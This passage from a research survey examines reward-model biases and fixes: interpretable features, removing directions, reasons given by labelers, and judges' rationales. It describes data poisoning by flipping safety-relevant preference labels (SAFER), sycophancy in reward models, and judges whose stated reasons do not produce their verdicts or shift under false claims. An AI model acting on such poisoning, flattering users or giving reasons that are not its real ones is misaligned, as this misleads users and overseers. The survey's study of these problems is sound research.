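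The datasets also conflict. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in Anthropic's comparisons. Developers often combine several datasets to train one reward model, and the opposing preferences may then cancel out or have unexpected effects.

Movva et al. note that their features only correlate with people's choices and may not have caused them. This matters less for predicting a reward model's behaviour, because a reward model can learn from a correlation whatever its origin. A bigger limitation is how much the features leave out. On average they achieve 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure is 93% for LMArena but only 30% for Anthropic's comparisons, where much of what a reward model learns must lie outside the 32 features.

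Movva et al. compared their method with the older *Inverse Constitutional AI*, taking the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the older method's 50. *Inverse Constitutional AI* tended to produce general principles and missed LMArena users' preference against refusals.

That is the preference they tried to correct. LMArena is a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. In pairs where the refusal feature was strong, one response typically properly refused a harmful request and the other complied, and users overwhelmingly voted for the one that complied. A reward model that learns this preference predicts its labelers correctly, so it has no bias by their standard, and anyone who corrects the data has to decide that they were wrong. The model probably is biased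 by the two-sided definition, because a judge like Claude would presumably favour the refusal.

Movva et al. did so by reversing the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest. They then trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the relabelled data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models. Its accuracy on safety was 46.2%, up from 8.9% with the original labels, while guessing would give 25%. Other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not get significantly worse. The original labels had made the reward model choose unsafe responses much more often than chance. Relabelling largely removed that tendency, but the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

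## Features inside the reward model

A sparse autoencoder can break down a reward model's own activations into features, much as Movva et al. used one to break down the differences between responses. If a readable feature raises the reward of bad answers, a developer can try to remove it from the trained reward model without new preference data or retraining.

### How a reward splits into contributions

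A reward model's last layer, called the head, computes the reward as a weighted sum of a list of numbers called the hidden vector, h. If the head's weights are w, the reward is w · h. The individual products in this sum don't explain much, because a single number in h usually responds to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites h in terms of features that are easier to read. Its encoder gives each feature an activation z and sets all but the largest few to zero. Its decoder holds one direction f for each feature and tries to rebuild the original vector from the active ones:

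h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃ + …

Training makes the rebuilt vector as close to h as possible. Because each text gets only a few features, many of them end up tracking one recognisable thing, even though the training doesn't require a feature to mean anything.

Because the head is linear, each feature contributes its activation multiplied by w · f, which is the reward for one unit of that feature. Suppose three features account for the rewards of the two answers about elections:

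| Feature | Reward per unit | Confident answer: activation | Contribution | Refusal: activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Politeness | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 2.0 | | 1.0 |

The confident answer scores 1.0 higher than the refusal. If the head added nothing for confidence, that lead would shrink to 0.5. If it added nothing for detail, the refusal would score higher, but the reward model would also stop rewarding detail in accurate answers.

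In real reward models, this split is only approximate. The rebuilt vector never quite equals h, and the part the autoencoder misses may carry some of the reward. If the autoencoder reads an earlier layer, the later layers can combine its features in nonlinear ways, so a feature has no fixed reward per unit. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether a feature's name is right.

### A reward model built on features

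*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2025) avoids the first two problems by putting the autoencoder inside the reward model. The design, SARM, keeps the lower half of a Llama 3 model, places the encoder on top and feeds the features directly to the head. The reward is then exactly the weighted sum of the feature activations.

The autoencoder was trained on web text, using only the last token of each sentence to capture the meaning of whole sentences. The encoder was then frozen, and the layers below it and the head were trained on the public Skywork preference data. The largest version has 65,536 features and uses 192 of them for each response, so an exact explanation of one reward can have 192 terms.

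This version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. The best other reward model in the comparison scored 72.5, so the readable structure doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. Newer conventional reward models do better. Fein and colleagues measured 89.4 for the leading Skywork model, although the two papers may average the benchmark's categories differently.

GPT-4o named SARM's features from the texts that activated them. It described one feature with a positive weight as ethical considerations. One of that feature's three published examples is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature also responds to stock closing lines, part of the apparent reward for ethics may be closer to the bias towards "Hope this helps!" that Wang and colleagues found.

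Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could control the reward model by multiplying the weight of the feature most associated with safe responses by a constant. This raised the rewards of the preferred responses to safety prompts but hardly changed the rewards of all other responses, including the rejected responses to the same prompts.

This is an intervention, but much of the result follows from the design. Scaling a feature's weight necessarily changes the reward where the feature is active and nowhere else. Beyond that, the experiment shows only that this feature is active mainly in safe responses, which is a correlation. The shifts in the distribution of rewards also don't show whether the reward model chose the safer response more often.

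In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) leave the language model unchanged and train only a small head. They pick 256 feature directions by comparing how often each feature is active in preferred and rejected responses. Trained on about a thousand examples per task, the head matched or beat most conventional reward models trained on the same data. This shows that the chosen features predict preferences, but it doesn't test whether any of them causes a score.

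### Sorting preference data by safety features

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, use a reward model's features to find the preference pairs that matter most for safety. They proceed as follows:

1. Train Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters as reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs about safety.
2. Train an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from three-quarters of the way up the network.
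3. Add up each feature's activation over all preferred responses (P) and all rejected ones (R), and calculate (P − R) / (P + R + C). The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores.
4. Have GPT-4o rate the relevance to safety of the features with the largest positive or negative scores, and keep those with the top rating. This left 32.
5. Score every preference pair by how much more strongly the preferred response shows the safe features, and how much less strongly the unsafe ones, than the rejected response does.

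They then poisoned the data by flipping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, and trained new reward models on it. The table shows the larger model's accuracy on RewardBench. For the reward-gap method, they chose pairs by the difference between the two rewards.

| How they chose the pairs | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flipping | 94.9% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
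| Random | 94.7% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| Reward gap | 93.2% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| Safety features | 86.9% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

The features picked out pairs that did a lot of damage to safety and none to chat. Using the features to clean the data had a much smaller effect. Shi and colleagues deleted between 2% and 10% of the pairs, starting with the lowest-scoring. Safety accuracy rose by at most 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger, and by about 1 point on average. They report no error bars. With random deletion, the smaller model's score ranged from 91.2% to 93.0%, and two of the paper's tables give different results for deleting 8%. Still, at every proportion, deleting the lowest-scoring pairs gave better results than deleting pairs at random.

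The comparison with random flips shows that a reward model learns about safety from the chosen pairs, but not that the 32 features cause any score. The new reward models were trained afresh from the original Llama models and may not contain the same features. The features only sorted the data, which any good detector of safe responses could have done.

In an appendix, Shi and colleagues test one feature directly by multiplying its activation by five. The rewards of 20 preferred responses to safety prompts rose by 1.04 on average, and those of 20 preferred chat responses rose by 0.02. So this feature can raise the reward, but they did not switch it off, which would have shown how much it contributes at its normal strength.

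Some of the descriptions also look doubtful. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm, but it is more active in the preferred responses. Perhaps the feature responds to refusals in which the harm is mentioned. A developer who trusted the description might suppress the feature and make the reward model less safe.

### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues edit reward models without an autoencoder. They take responses with and without an attribute, average the hidden vectors of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p. They then remove the part of every hidden vector that lies along it:

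h′ = h − (p · h)p

They call this mechanistic reward shaping. If the head is linear, changing its weights to w − (w · p)p and leaving h unchanged gives the same rewards. The edited head's reward doesn't change when h moves along p.

The tests covered five reward models: three from the Skywork-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and the older DeBERTa model. For length, p came from the short and long correct answers to maths problems. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer to an incorrect one.

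| Reward model | Short answers: before | After | Long answers: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The edit made four models more likely to accept long correct answers, although the leading model, Skywork-Llama-8B, improved only slightly. In DeBERTa, it removed the preference for length, and accuracy on long answers fell to chance because the model's apparent skill on these problems had come entirely from that preference.

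The method also reduced the penalty for admitting uncertainty. Before the edit, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, because the models often scored an unhedged wrong answer above the hedged correct one. After the edit, hedging barely lowered accuracy on average.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B almost always preferred a correct answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. After the edit, it preferred the unhedged version 65% of the time on questions where it could identify the correct answer and 34% of the time on the others. The model evidently had some information about its own uncertainty that the bias had hidden. But the edit overcorrected, since the model now prefers needless hedging on about a third of the questions it can answer.

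The right strength for removing a direction also varies by model. In another test, Fein and colleagues checked whether each model's preference for a high-confidence label correlated with getting the answer right. Fully removing the directions for confidence labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the correlation in Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35.

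Bias towards answers in certain positions fell greatly in DeBERTa, but Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions varied with the position of the correct answer as much as before.

All the edits combined lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and no model lost more than 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant degradation, but their statistical test only rules out a loss of more than 5 points, which they say is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

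They also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each maths problem. Removing the length direction raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. They did not train a policy on the edited rewards.

### Where one direction is not enough

The method failed to fix sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer and had the user suggest an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. The edit couldn't reduce this preference without also making the models agree less with users who were right, or causing other losses.

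The formula shows how this can happen. Let p be the direction for agreeing with a wrong suggestion and q the direction for agreeing with a right one, both of length 1. Removing p lowers the reward for q by (w · p)(p · q). If each kind of agreement earns 1 point per unit and p · q is 0.6, the reward for q falls from 1 to 0.4. The edit leaves the reward for q unchanged only if the two directions are perpendicular.

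Fein and colleagues distinguish low-complexity biases (length, uncertainty and position) from high-complexity ones, which include sensitivity to the styles of particular language models. The evidence for this sensitivity is indirect. Rewards correlate with how typical a response is of a given model, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. The researchers argue that such styles are too closely tied to content for a single direction to capture. A reward model may inherit part of this preference from the language model it was built from.

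The classification depends on both the bias and the edit. If an edit along one direction fails to remove sycophancy, an edit along several directions, or along a direction found from different examples, might still work.

### Editing neurons or the head

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* edits individual neurons throughout the network. Its method, CIRM, finds the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with the four countable surface features mentioned earlier and a fifth, the share of words repeated from the prompt. Most of these neurons are in the early layers. CIRM sets them to their median values whenever the reward model scores a response. Although CIRM selects the neurons by correlation, changing them tests whether they affect the reward.

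CIRM seems to affect accuracy only a little. On RewardBench, it raised accuracy from 88.96% to 89.13% for GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and from 86.68% to 86.80% for FsfairX. For FsfairX, subtracting a penalty for each character did better overall, at 89.67%. The penalty lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5% when the better response was longer, a drop that CIRM avoided. But CIRM barely changed accuracy when the better response was shorter (from 77.9% to 78.0%), and those are the cases a length correction should fix.

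The developers then had each reward model label preference data and trained Llama-3-8B on the labels with DPO. With FsfairX, CIRM raised the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 49.7% to 51.2%. Less biased data probably doesn't explain this improvement, because the edited FsfairX preferred the longer response about as often as the original did (63.4% of pairs, compared with 63.2%) and preferred the response with more bold text slightly more often. With GRM, the edit did reduce the preference for longer responses, from 54.9% to 51.7%, and the policy's win rate rose from 47.5% to 50.1%.

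*BiasReducer*, which edits only the head, starts from an autoencoder in which its developers reserve one feature for each attribute on a list. Then they calculate C, the covariance between the hidden vector and that feature's activation, and edit the head along it:

w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

With λ at 1, this is the same edit as Fein and colleagues', with C in place of p. An earlier method by some of the same researchers, *HARVE* (2026), also edits the head but needs someone to name the bias first. *BiasReducer* applies up to four of its edits to each new dataset, based on how strongly the rewards there depend on each attribute and how much each edit would change those rewards.

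The edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. On Arena-StyleConflict, this brought the models from far below chance to roughly chance. In the first two benchmarks, the wrong response has the more polished style, so a reward model that simply penalised polish would score well. These benchmarks therefore measure the reduction in bias better than any loss of accuracy elsewhere. The developers accepted some loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs, up to a fixed limit, and made each edit as strong as that limit allowed.

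They also trained policies with RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model that had improved most. The table compares policies trained on the original and edited rewards, as rated by Claude Sonnet 5.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
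| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The drop in sycophancy doesn't necessarily contradict Fein and colleagues' findings, because the two tests measure different things. Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers, so their results show whether a policy agrees less often with users who are right. Claude would rate less flattery as an improvement even if the policy also agreed less often with these users.

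### Are readable features useful?

The edits that worked best relied least on readable directions. Fein and colleagues used a difference of averages because it had detected concepts best in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding and steering concepts in language models. Even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders on that benchmark.

*BiasReducer* compares two directions for editing a reward model's head, using a single edit per dataset. One is the direction that an autoencoder's decoder uses for a feature when it rebuilds the hidden vector. Editing along this direction improved accuracy on the three benchmarks by only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points, while editing along the covariance direction improved it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points.

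The example with three features suggests why. Suppose the feature directions are perpendicular and of length 1. Editing along the decoder direction for confidence removes only the reward for confidence, and the confident answer still scores higher than the refusal, 1.5 to 1.0. But confident answers also tend to be detailed. If confidence has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with detail, C consists of one part confidence and half a part detail. With λ at 1, editing along C lowers the reward for detail from 1.0 to 0.6 per unit and the reward for confidence from 0.5 to −0.3. The confident answer then scores 0.6, which is lower than the refusal's score.

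The covariance edit is more powerful because it also affects whatever tends to accompany confidence. This also makes it harder to describe and means it reduces the reward for detail even in honest answers. Editing one easily interpreted feature may not be enough to fix a bias that is spread over several features in the reward model.

Measures of readability also predict usefulness only loosely. Without the training that ties each reserved feature to natural differences in its attribute, the average correlation between feature and attribute fell from 0.55 to 0.17. The edits still gained 7.1, 13.7 and 2.8 points, compared with best averages of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 for the full method.

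Other results favour readable features. The same developers tried an ordinary autoencoder and then matched each attribute to the feature that tracked it best. The correlation was only 0.26, and the edits gained much less than with the full method. In SARM, replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 73.6 to 68.4. So the learned features helped, but a better test would compare SARM with the same half of the network under an ordinary head, and the main comparisons don't include that.

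Shi and colleagues found that features worked better for choosing training data than having GPT-4o mini score the preference pairs directly. Flipping the 5% of pairs that GPT-4o mini ranked highest left the smaller reward model's safety accuracy at 91.9%, compared with 71.8% when the pairs were chosen using the safety features. They didn't try a simple difference of averages, the method that did so well in *AxBench*.

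Researchers can train an autoencoder without already suspecting a bias, which is an advantage over a direction computed as a difference of averages, since that requires examples with and without the attribute. But *BiasReducer* got its larger gains by reserving features for a list of attributes, which gives up this advantage.

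## Reasons given by people and by reward models

Someone has to work out what an internal feature means, but a stated reason, or rationale, is already in words. If a labeler picks the confident answer about elections and adds "because it explains what electors do", the rationale gives the reward model some evidence that the labeler preferred the answer for its explanation rather than its tone.

Researchers use stated reasons in three ways. Labelers can give reasons for their preferences, which then serve as extra training data. Researchers can also show a person an explanation of a reward model's scores and use the person's objections to correct the model. Finally, a reward model can write out reasons before it gives a verdict, as many newer ones do. The experiments with labelers' reasons and corrected explanations mostly use simulated robots and small grid worlds, where the reward model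 scores a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) instead of a written response.

### Telling a reward model what mattered

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the annotator prefers a trajectory that ends with a large red box to one that ends with a small blue box. A reward model can predict all these choices by rewarding red, and it may then favour a small red box over a large blue one. The annotator could resolve the ambiguity by adding "because the box is large".

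Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a trainable encoder to turn each trajectory into a vector φ. A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector t and the reason into a vector p. The reward is φ · t. ReCouPLe then splits φ in two:

part along the reason = ((φ · p) / (p · p)) p

remainder = φ − part along the reason

Fein and colleagues used the same kind of split to delete the part along an unwanted direction. ReCouPLe keeps both parts but trains the encoder so that the part along the reason accounts for the preference.

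Suppose p is (1, 0) and t is (0.8, 0.6). An encoder that has learned only about colour might map the large red box to (0, 3) and the small blue one to (0, 0). Their rewards are 1.8 and 0, so an ordinary reward model would give the annotator's choice a probability of 0.86 and have little left to learn. But the part of the reward along the reason is 0 for both trajectories. One of ReCouPLe's losses requires this part to predict the preference by itself, and here it gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 0.5. A second loss, the consistency loss, penalises any difference between the remainders of the two rewards, and here they differ by 1.8. Moving the large red box to (3, 0) would satisfy both losses. A third term stops the part along the reason from becoming the whole reward. In a looser version, the remainders may differ as long as the parts along the reason differ more.

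The encoder could still place redness along p, because p is only a list of numbers and the encoder has to learn from the comparisons which property of a trajectory to align with it. The experiments avoid this problem by using the same reason in several tasks. The larger cube is red when the robot has to pick it up or pull it, and blue when the robot has to push or place it. An encoder that places redness along p will therefore fail on half of the tasks, whereas one that places size along p can work for all of them.

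After training, Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours and checked how often each reward model still preferred the trajectory with the larger cube. The table shows the results for picking up a cube.

| Method | Object positions, two tasks | Camera images, two tasks | Camera images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model per task | 54% | 17% | 17% |
| Shared reward model, no reasons | 60% | 17% | 53% |
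| Reasons as an extra training target | 62% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63% | 43% | 96% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82% | 71% | 96% |

A score of 17% means that the reward model was mostly following colour. Training on more tasks helped even without reasons, because colour predicts the preference less well when its meaning varies between tasks. With four tasks and object positions as input, the shared model without reasons averaged 86% and the strict version of ReCouPLe averaged 88%, so the reasons made little difference there.

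The consistency loss accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the two-task average for object positions fell from 87% to 73%, close to the 71% of the shared model that had no reasons. Giving a reward model the right reason evidently isn't enough if other properties can still explain the preference. Not every comparison needs a reason, though. When only a quarter had one, accuracy on picking up the cube was 78%, compared with 82% when all did.

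Hwang and colleagues also tested whether reasons carry over to a new task. They trained models on three robot tasks with varied reasons, such as keeping a firm grasp, and tested them on a fourth. The shared model without reasons chose correctly 55% of the time, while the two versions of ReCouPLe did so 63% and 66% of the time. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also did better on the new task.

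In an earlier method, *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), annotators mark the timesteps that mattered in each trajectory instead of explaining their reasons. The reward model's gradients measure how strongly the reward at each step responds to small changes in the input, and an extra loss trains these gradients to be large at the marked steps and small elsewhere. Karalus tested this on three simulated walking robots with 700 comparisons each and reports that it can speed up learning. But a mark identifies only the timestep, so if a robot stumbles and slows down in the same step, the mark doesn't indicate which of the two the annotator disliked.

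### When people's reasons are wrong

All of these experiments used programs in place of human annotators. For the tests on a new task, the program calculated how much each component of the true reward had contributed to the preference, and usually gave one of the largest contributors as the reason. The reasons were therefore close to true by construction, but people might give less accurate ones.

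In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and justify their choices. In four trials per person, the justification page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice. Participants didn't notice the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. The page then showed the rejected response, which calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

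The page didn't show the two responses side by side, so participants had to rely on memory. Some of their justifications also still fitted their original choice. The result shows that people can easily justify a choice they didn't make, but not that their reasons for real choices are usually wrong.

A labeler's reason can also be useful even if it didn't cause the choice. Suppose a confident tone sways a labeler, who then writes "because it is accurate". If the answer is accurate, a reward model that learns from the stated reason will learn something better than the labeler's actual motive. If the answer gives the wrong number of electors, as the confident answer does, the reward model will learn to treat a confident error as accurate. For training, the most important things are that the reason is good and that it is true of the response.

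### Correcting a reward through its explanation

A reward model can also produce explanations for a person to check. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from trajectories in which the driver always stops for people walking dogs. The data fit a reward for stopping when there is a person or a dog just as well as a reward for stopping only when there are both. A car that learned the second reward might not stop for a dog on its own.

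Their method, REVEALE, works as follows:

1. Estimate how probable each possible reward function is, given a set of ranked trajectories.
2. Take the most probable one. For each of several test situations from the training data, show a tester the reward and how much each feature (such as "person" or "dog") contributes to it.
3. The tester accepts or rejects each explanation. After a rejection, the tester either supplies the correct contributions or sees the explanation from another plausible reward function and picks the better of the two.
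4. Rule out or penalise reward functions whose explanations conflict with this feedback, and return to step 2 until the explanations pass every test.

In the example, the explanation of the car's reward for a situation with both a person and a dog shows a low weight for "dog". The tester can see that the weight is wrong without thinking of a dog running loose. The method is attractive mainly because nobody has to foresee the situation in which the reward would fail.

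The simplest explanation is the gradient, which shows how much the reward changes when each feature increases slightly. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the list of weights. One correct explanation from the tester therefore identifies the reward function, but only because the tester has written that function down. It is more realistic to have the tester choose between two explanations. If the pairs of explanations are random, each choice rules out half of the remaining reward functions on average, so seven choices would remove 99% of them.

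Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five small simulated domains, each with a gap or a misleading correlation in the training data. They used 64 choices between explanations in each of the first three domains, which have linear rewards, and 256 in each of the other two, which use neural networks. The table gives the average true reward that the resulting policies earned in new environments. Saliency maps here are the absolute values of the gradient.

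| Domain | Problem in the training data | No explanations | Gradients | Saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | Water is always in the same places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | Dogs always come with people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | Lava never appears | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | Roads with good mobile reception have more accidents | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
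| CoinRush | Coins and enemies have fixed colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Gradients brought the policies close to the best possible result in four domains and helped in the fifth. More trajectories from the same source would not have produced these gains, because accuracy stopped improving after 128 trajectories for the linear rewards and 1,024 for the neural networks.

Saliency maps helped in most domains but made results much worse in DogWalk. They correctly identified dogs as important, but they do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, so testers could not tell whether the car should stop for dogs or ignore them. With five features, up to 32 reward functions can share the same saliency map. A tester can therefore approve an accurate but incomplete explanation even when the reward is the opposite of what the tester wants.

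The tester was presumably a program that knew the true reward, since each result averages 60 runs with dozens or hundreds of choices in each. Mahmud and colleagues also rely on a handful of readable features, whereas a reward model for text has thousands of numbers in its hidden vector. A sparse autoencoder could supply features for a tester to check, but only if they were named correctly. However, REVEALE calculates its explanations from the reward function, so they can't be invented to please the tester, as a language model's reasons for its own verdict could be.

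### Comparing a judge's reasons with an expert's

A generative reward model is a language model that takes two responses, generates a critique, and then outputs a verdict on which response is better. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding each verdict that matches a human label. They can inspect the critique, but this kind of training doesn't check it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure how well such critiques match the reasons of human experts. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset with written expert feedback, and had GPT-5 break the feedback on each into three to seven separate points. The model under test lists its five most important reasons. Another language model matches these to the expert's points, one to one so that a single vague reason can't match several points, and scores each match from 0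 to 1. The resulting measure, called rationale consistency, is the total score divided by the number of expert points, averaged over all comparisons.

In one comparison, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for something called Tips. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both choose the second response, as the experts did. The experts made four points, including that the first response breaks the limit and never mentions Tips. o3's explanation includes three of these points and scores 75%. o3-mini's explanation favors the second response for its emojis and for a heading that labels its ads as under 100 characters. It includes none of the experts' points and scores 0%.

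Across the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash differed in the same way. The best of the 19 models reached only about 40% consistency. A second human expert's score would make that figure easier to interpret, because another expert might also notice different things. The points cover only faults, so a judge gets no credit for naming a real merit of the better response.

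To improve consistency, Wang, Liu and colleagues trained generative reward models with

reward = rationale score × outcome score

The outcome score is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. The rationale score depends on how many of the model's reasons match an expert's and on the order in which the model lists them. Suppose an expert made four points, and the model lists three reasons, of which the first and third match. The share of reasons so far that match is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the second and third reasons match instead, the score is 0.29.

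The table compares the model before training with two trained versions. CW-Atomic is a separate test on creative writing with different annotators.

| Training | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, CW-Atomic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons less like those of experts. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The combined reward almost eliminated such reasons and raised consistency on HelpSteer3 by 12 points. On creative writing, which was outside the domain of the training data, it raised consistency by only 1.4 points and mainly prevented a decline.

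The verdicts improved as well. Training with the combined reward instead of on verdicts alone raised the accuracy of the larger of two models, with 30 billion parameters, from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. On Arena Hard v2, a policy trained with the combined reward model scored 69.1% for creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdicts-only reward model. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The gain was larger in creative writing, even though the reward model's reasons there had hardly improved on those of the untrained model. Better reasons may therefore not fully explain the gains. The combined reward also gives the reward model more information per comparison than marking its verdict right or wrong.

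### Why right verdicts often come with bad reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, counted how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique. On HelpSteer3, the critique was flawed for 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model. In an illustrative case about the causes of the French Revolution, a reward model rates both responses as factually correct and ranks the first higher for its structure. The human also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors.

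The same researchers checked models' solutions to mathematics problems and found that correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. Suppose a judge finds the deciding flaw in 60% of comparisons and guesses in the rest. Half of its guesses are right, so 80% of its verdicts are right, and a quarter of those are lucky guesses. If a mathematics problem has 1,000 possible answers, a model that solves 60% of problems and guesses the rest will get another 0.04% right, so fewer than one in a thousand of its correct answers is a guess.

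This simple account fits the stronger models fairly well. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 82% of comparisons on HelpSteer3, so by this account 22% of its correct verdicts would be lucky guesses, which is close to the 26% that had flawed critiques. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives 54%, but only 44% of its correct verdicts had flawed critiques, so its wrong verdicts can't all be failed guesses.

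Here, a critique is "flawed" if another language model judges it too different from the human critique. This comparison was right in 45 of 49 hand-labelled cases. A language model that judged the critique without seeing a human one was right in only 36, which suggests that checking such reasons still requires human reasons for comparison.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also added a bonus for critiques that resemble human ones, but only when the verdict is correct. Because few datasets contain human critiques, they trained a second model to predict the bonus for the other data, and kept updating that model as the reward model's critiques changed. Their smaller reward model's published scores on seven benchmarks average 63.4%, about 1.9 points above the 61.6% reported without the bonus. The paper gives the average as 64.8%, which would make the gain 3.2 points. Four judge models compared policies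 trained on the two versions of the reward model. They preferred the policy trained on the version with the bonus in 52% of cases and the other policy in 39%. The preferred policy also gave shorter responses.

### Did the reason produce the verdict?

Neither of these training methods rewards a judge for basing its verdict on the reason it gives. A judge could pick the response with the tidier formatting and then look for a fault in the other one that an expert would mention. If formatting usually goes with quality, its verdicts will often be right, and if it is good at finding faults, its reasons will match the expert's. It would then receive a high reward for both, even though the fault it named had no effect on its choice.

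Even when a model writes its reasons before its verdict, it may already favour one response. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for its reasons alone, it started to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons. A judge can also argue for either response. In one of Wu's trials, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rejected a response as "unhelpful and repetitive". When the experimenter falsely claimed that it had preferred that response, it described the same text as focused and clear. It accepted the false claim in only this one of the pilot's 100 trials, but in a larger experiment with 15 models, six accepted such claims in 4% to 33% of trials.

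Conversely, a model's reasons may be the real ones even when they differ from an expert's. Perhaps o3-mini chose the second set of advertisements because of the emojis and the heading, as it wrote. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe such cases as deceptive alignment, but an accurate report of a shallow choice isn't deceptive, and a developer can learn from it what to fix. Training that model to give expert reasons could hide the problem if its verdicts still depended on emojis. The improved accuracy on RM-Bench, which includes pairs where style and substance conflict, suggests that the training changed more than the wording of the reasons, but it doesn't show that any particular reason produced a verdict.

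One could test this by changing what the reason refers to. Suppose two judges both reject the first set of advertisements and both write that it breaks the 100-character limit. An investigator makes two edited versions of the rejected set. One meets the limit but keeps its formatting, and the other still breaks the limit but has the labels and emojis of the winning set. Each judge then compares every version with the same winner many times, in both orders. The results might look like this:

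| Version of the rejected set | Judge A rejects it | Judge B rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| Meets the limit | 50% | 88% |
| Has labels and emojis | 88% | 50% |

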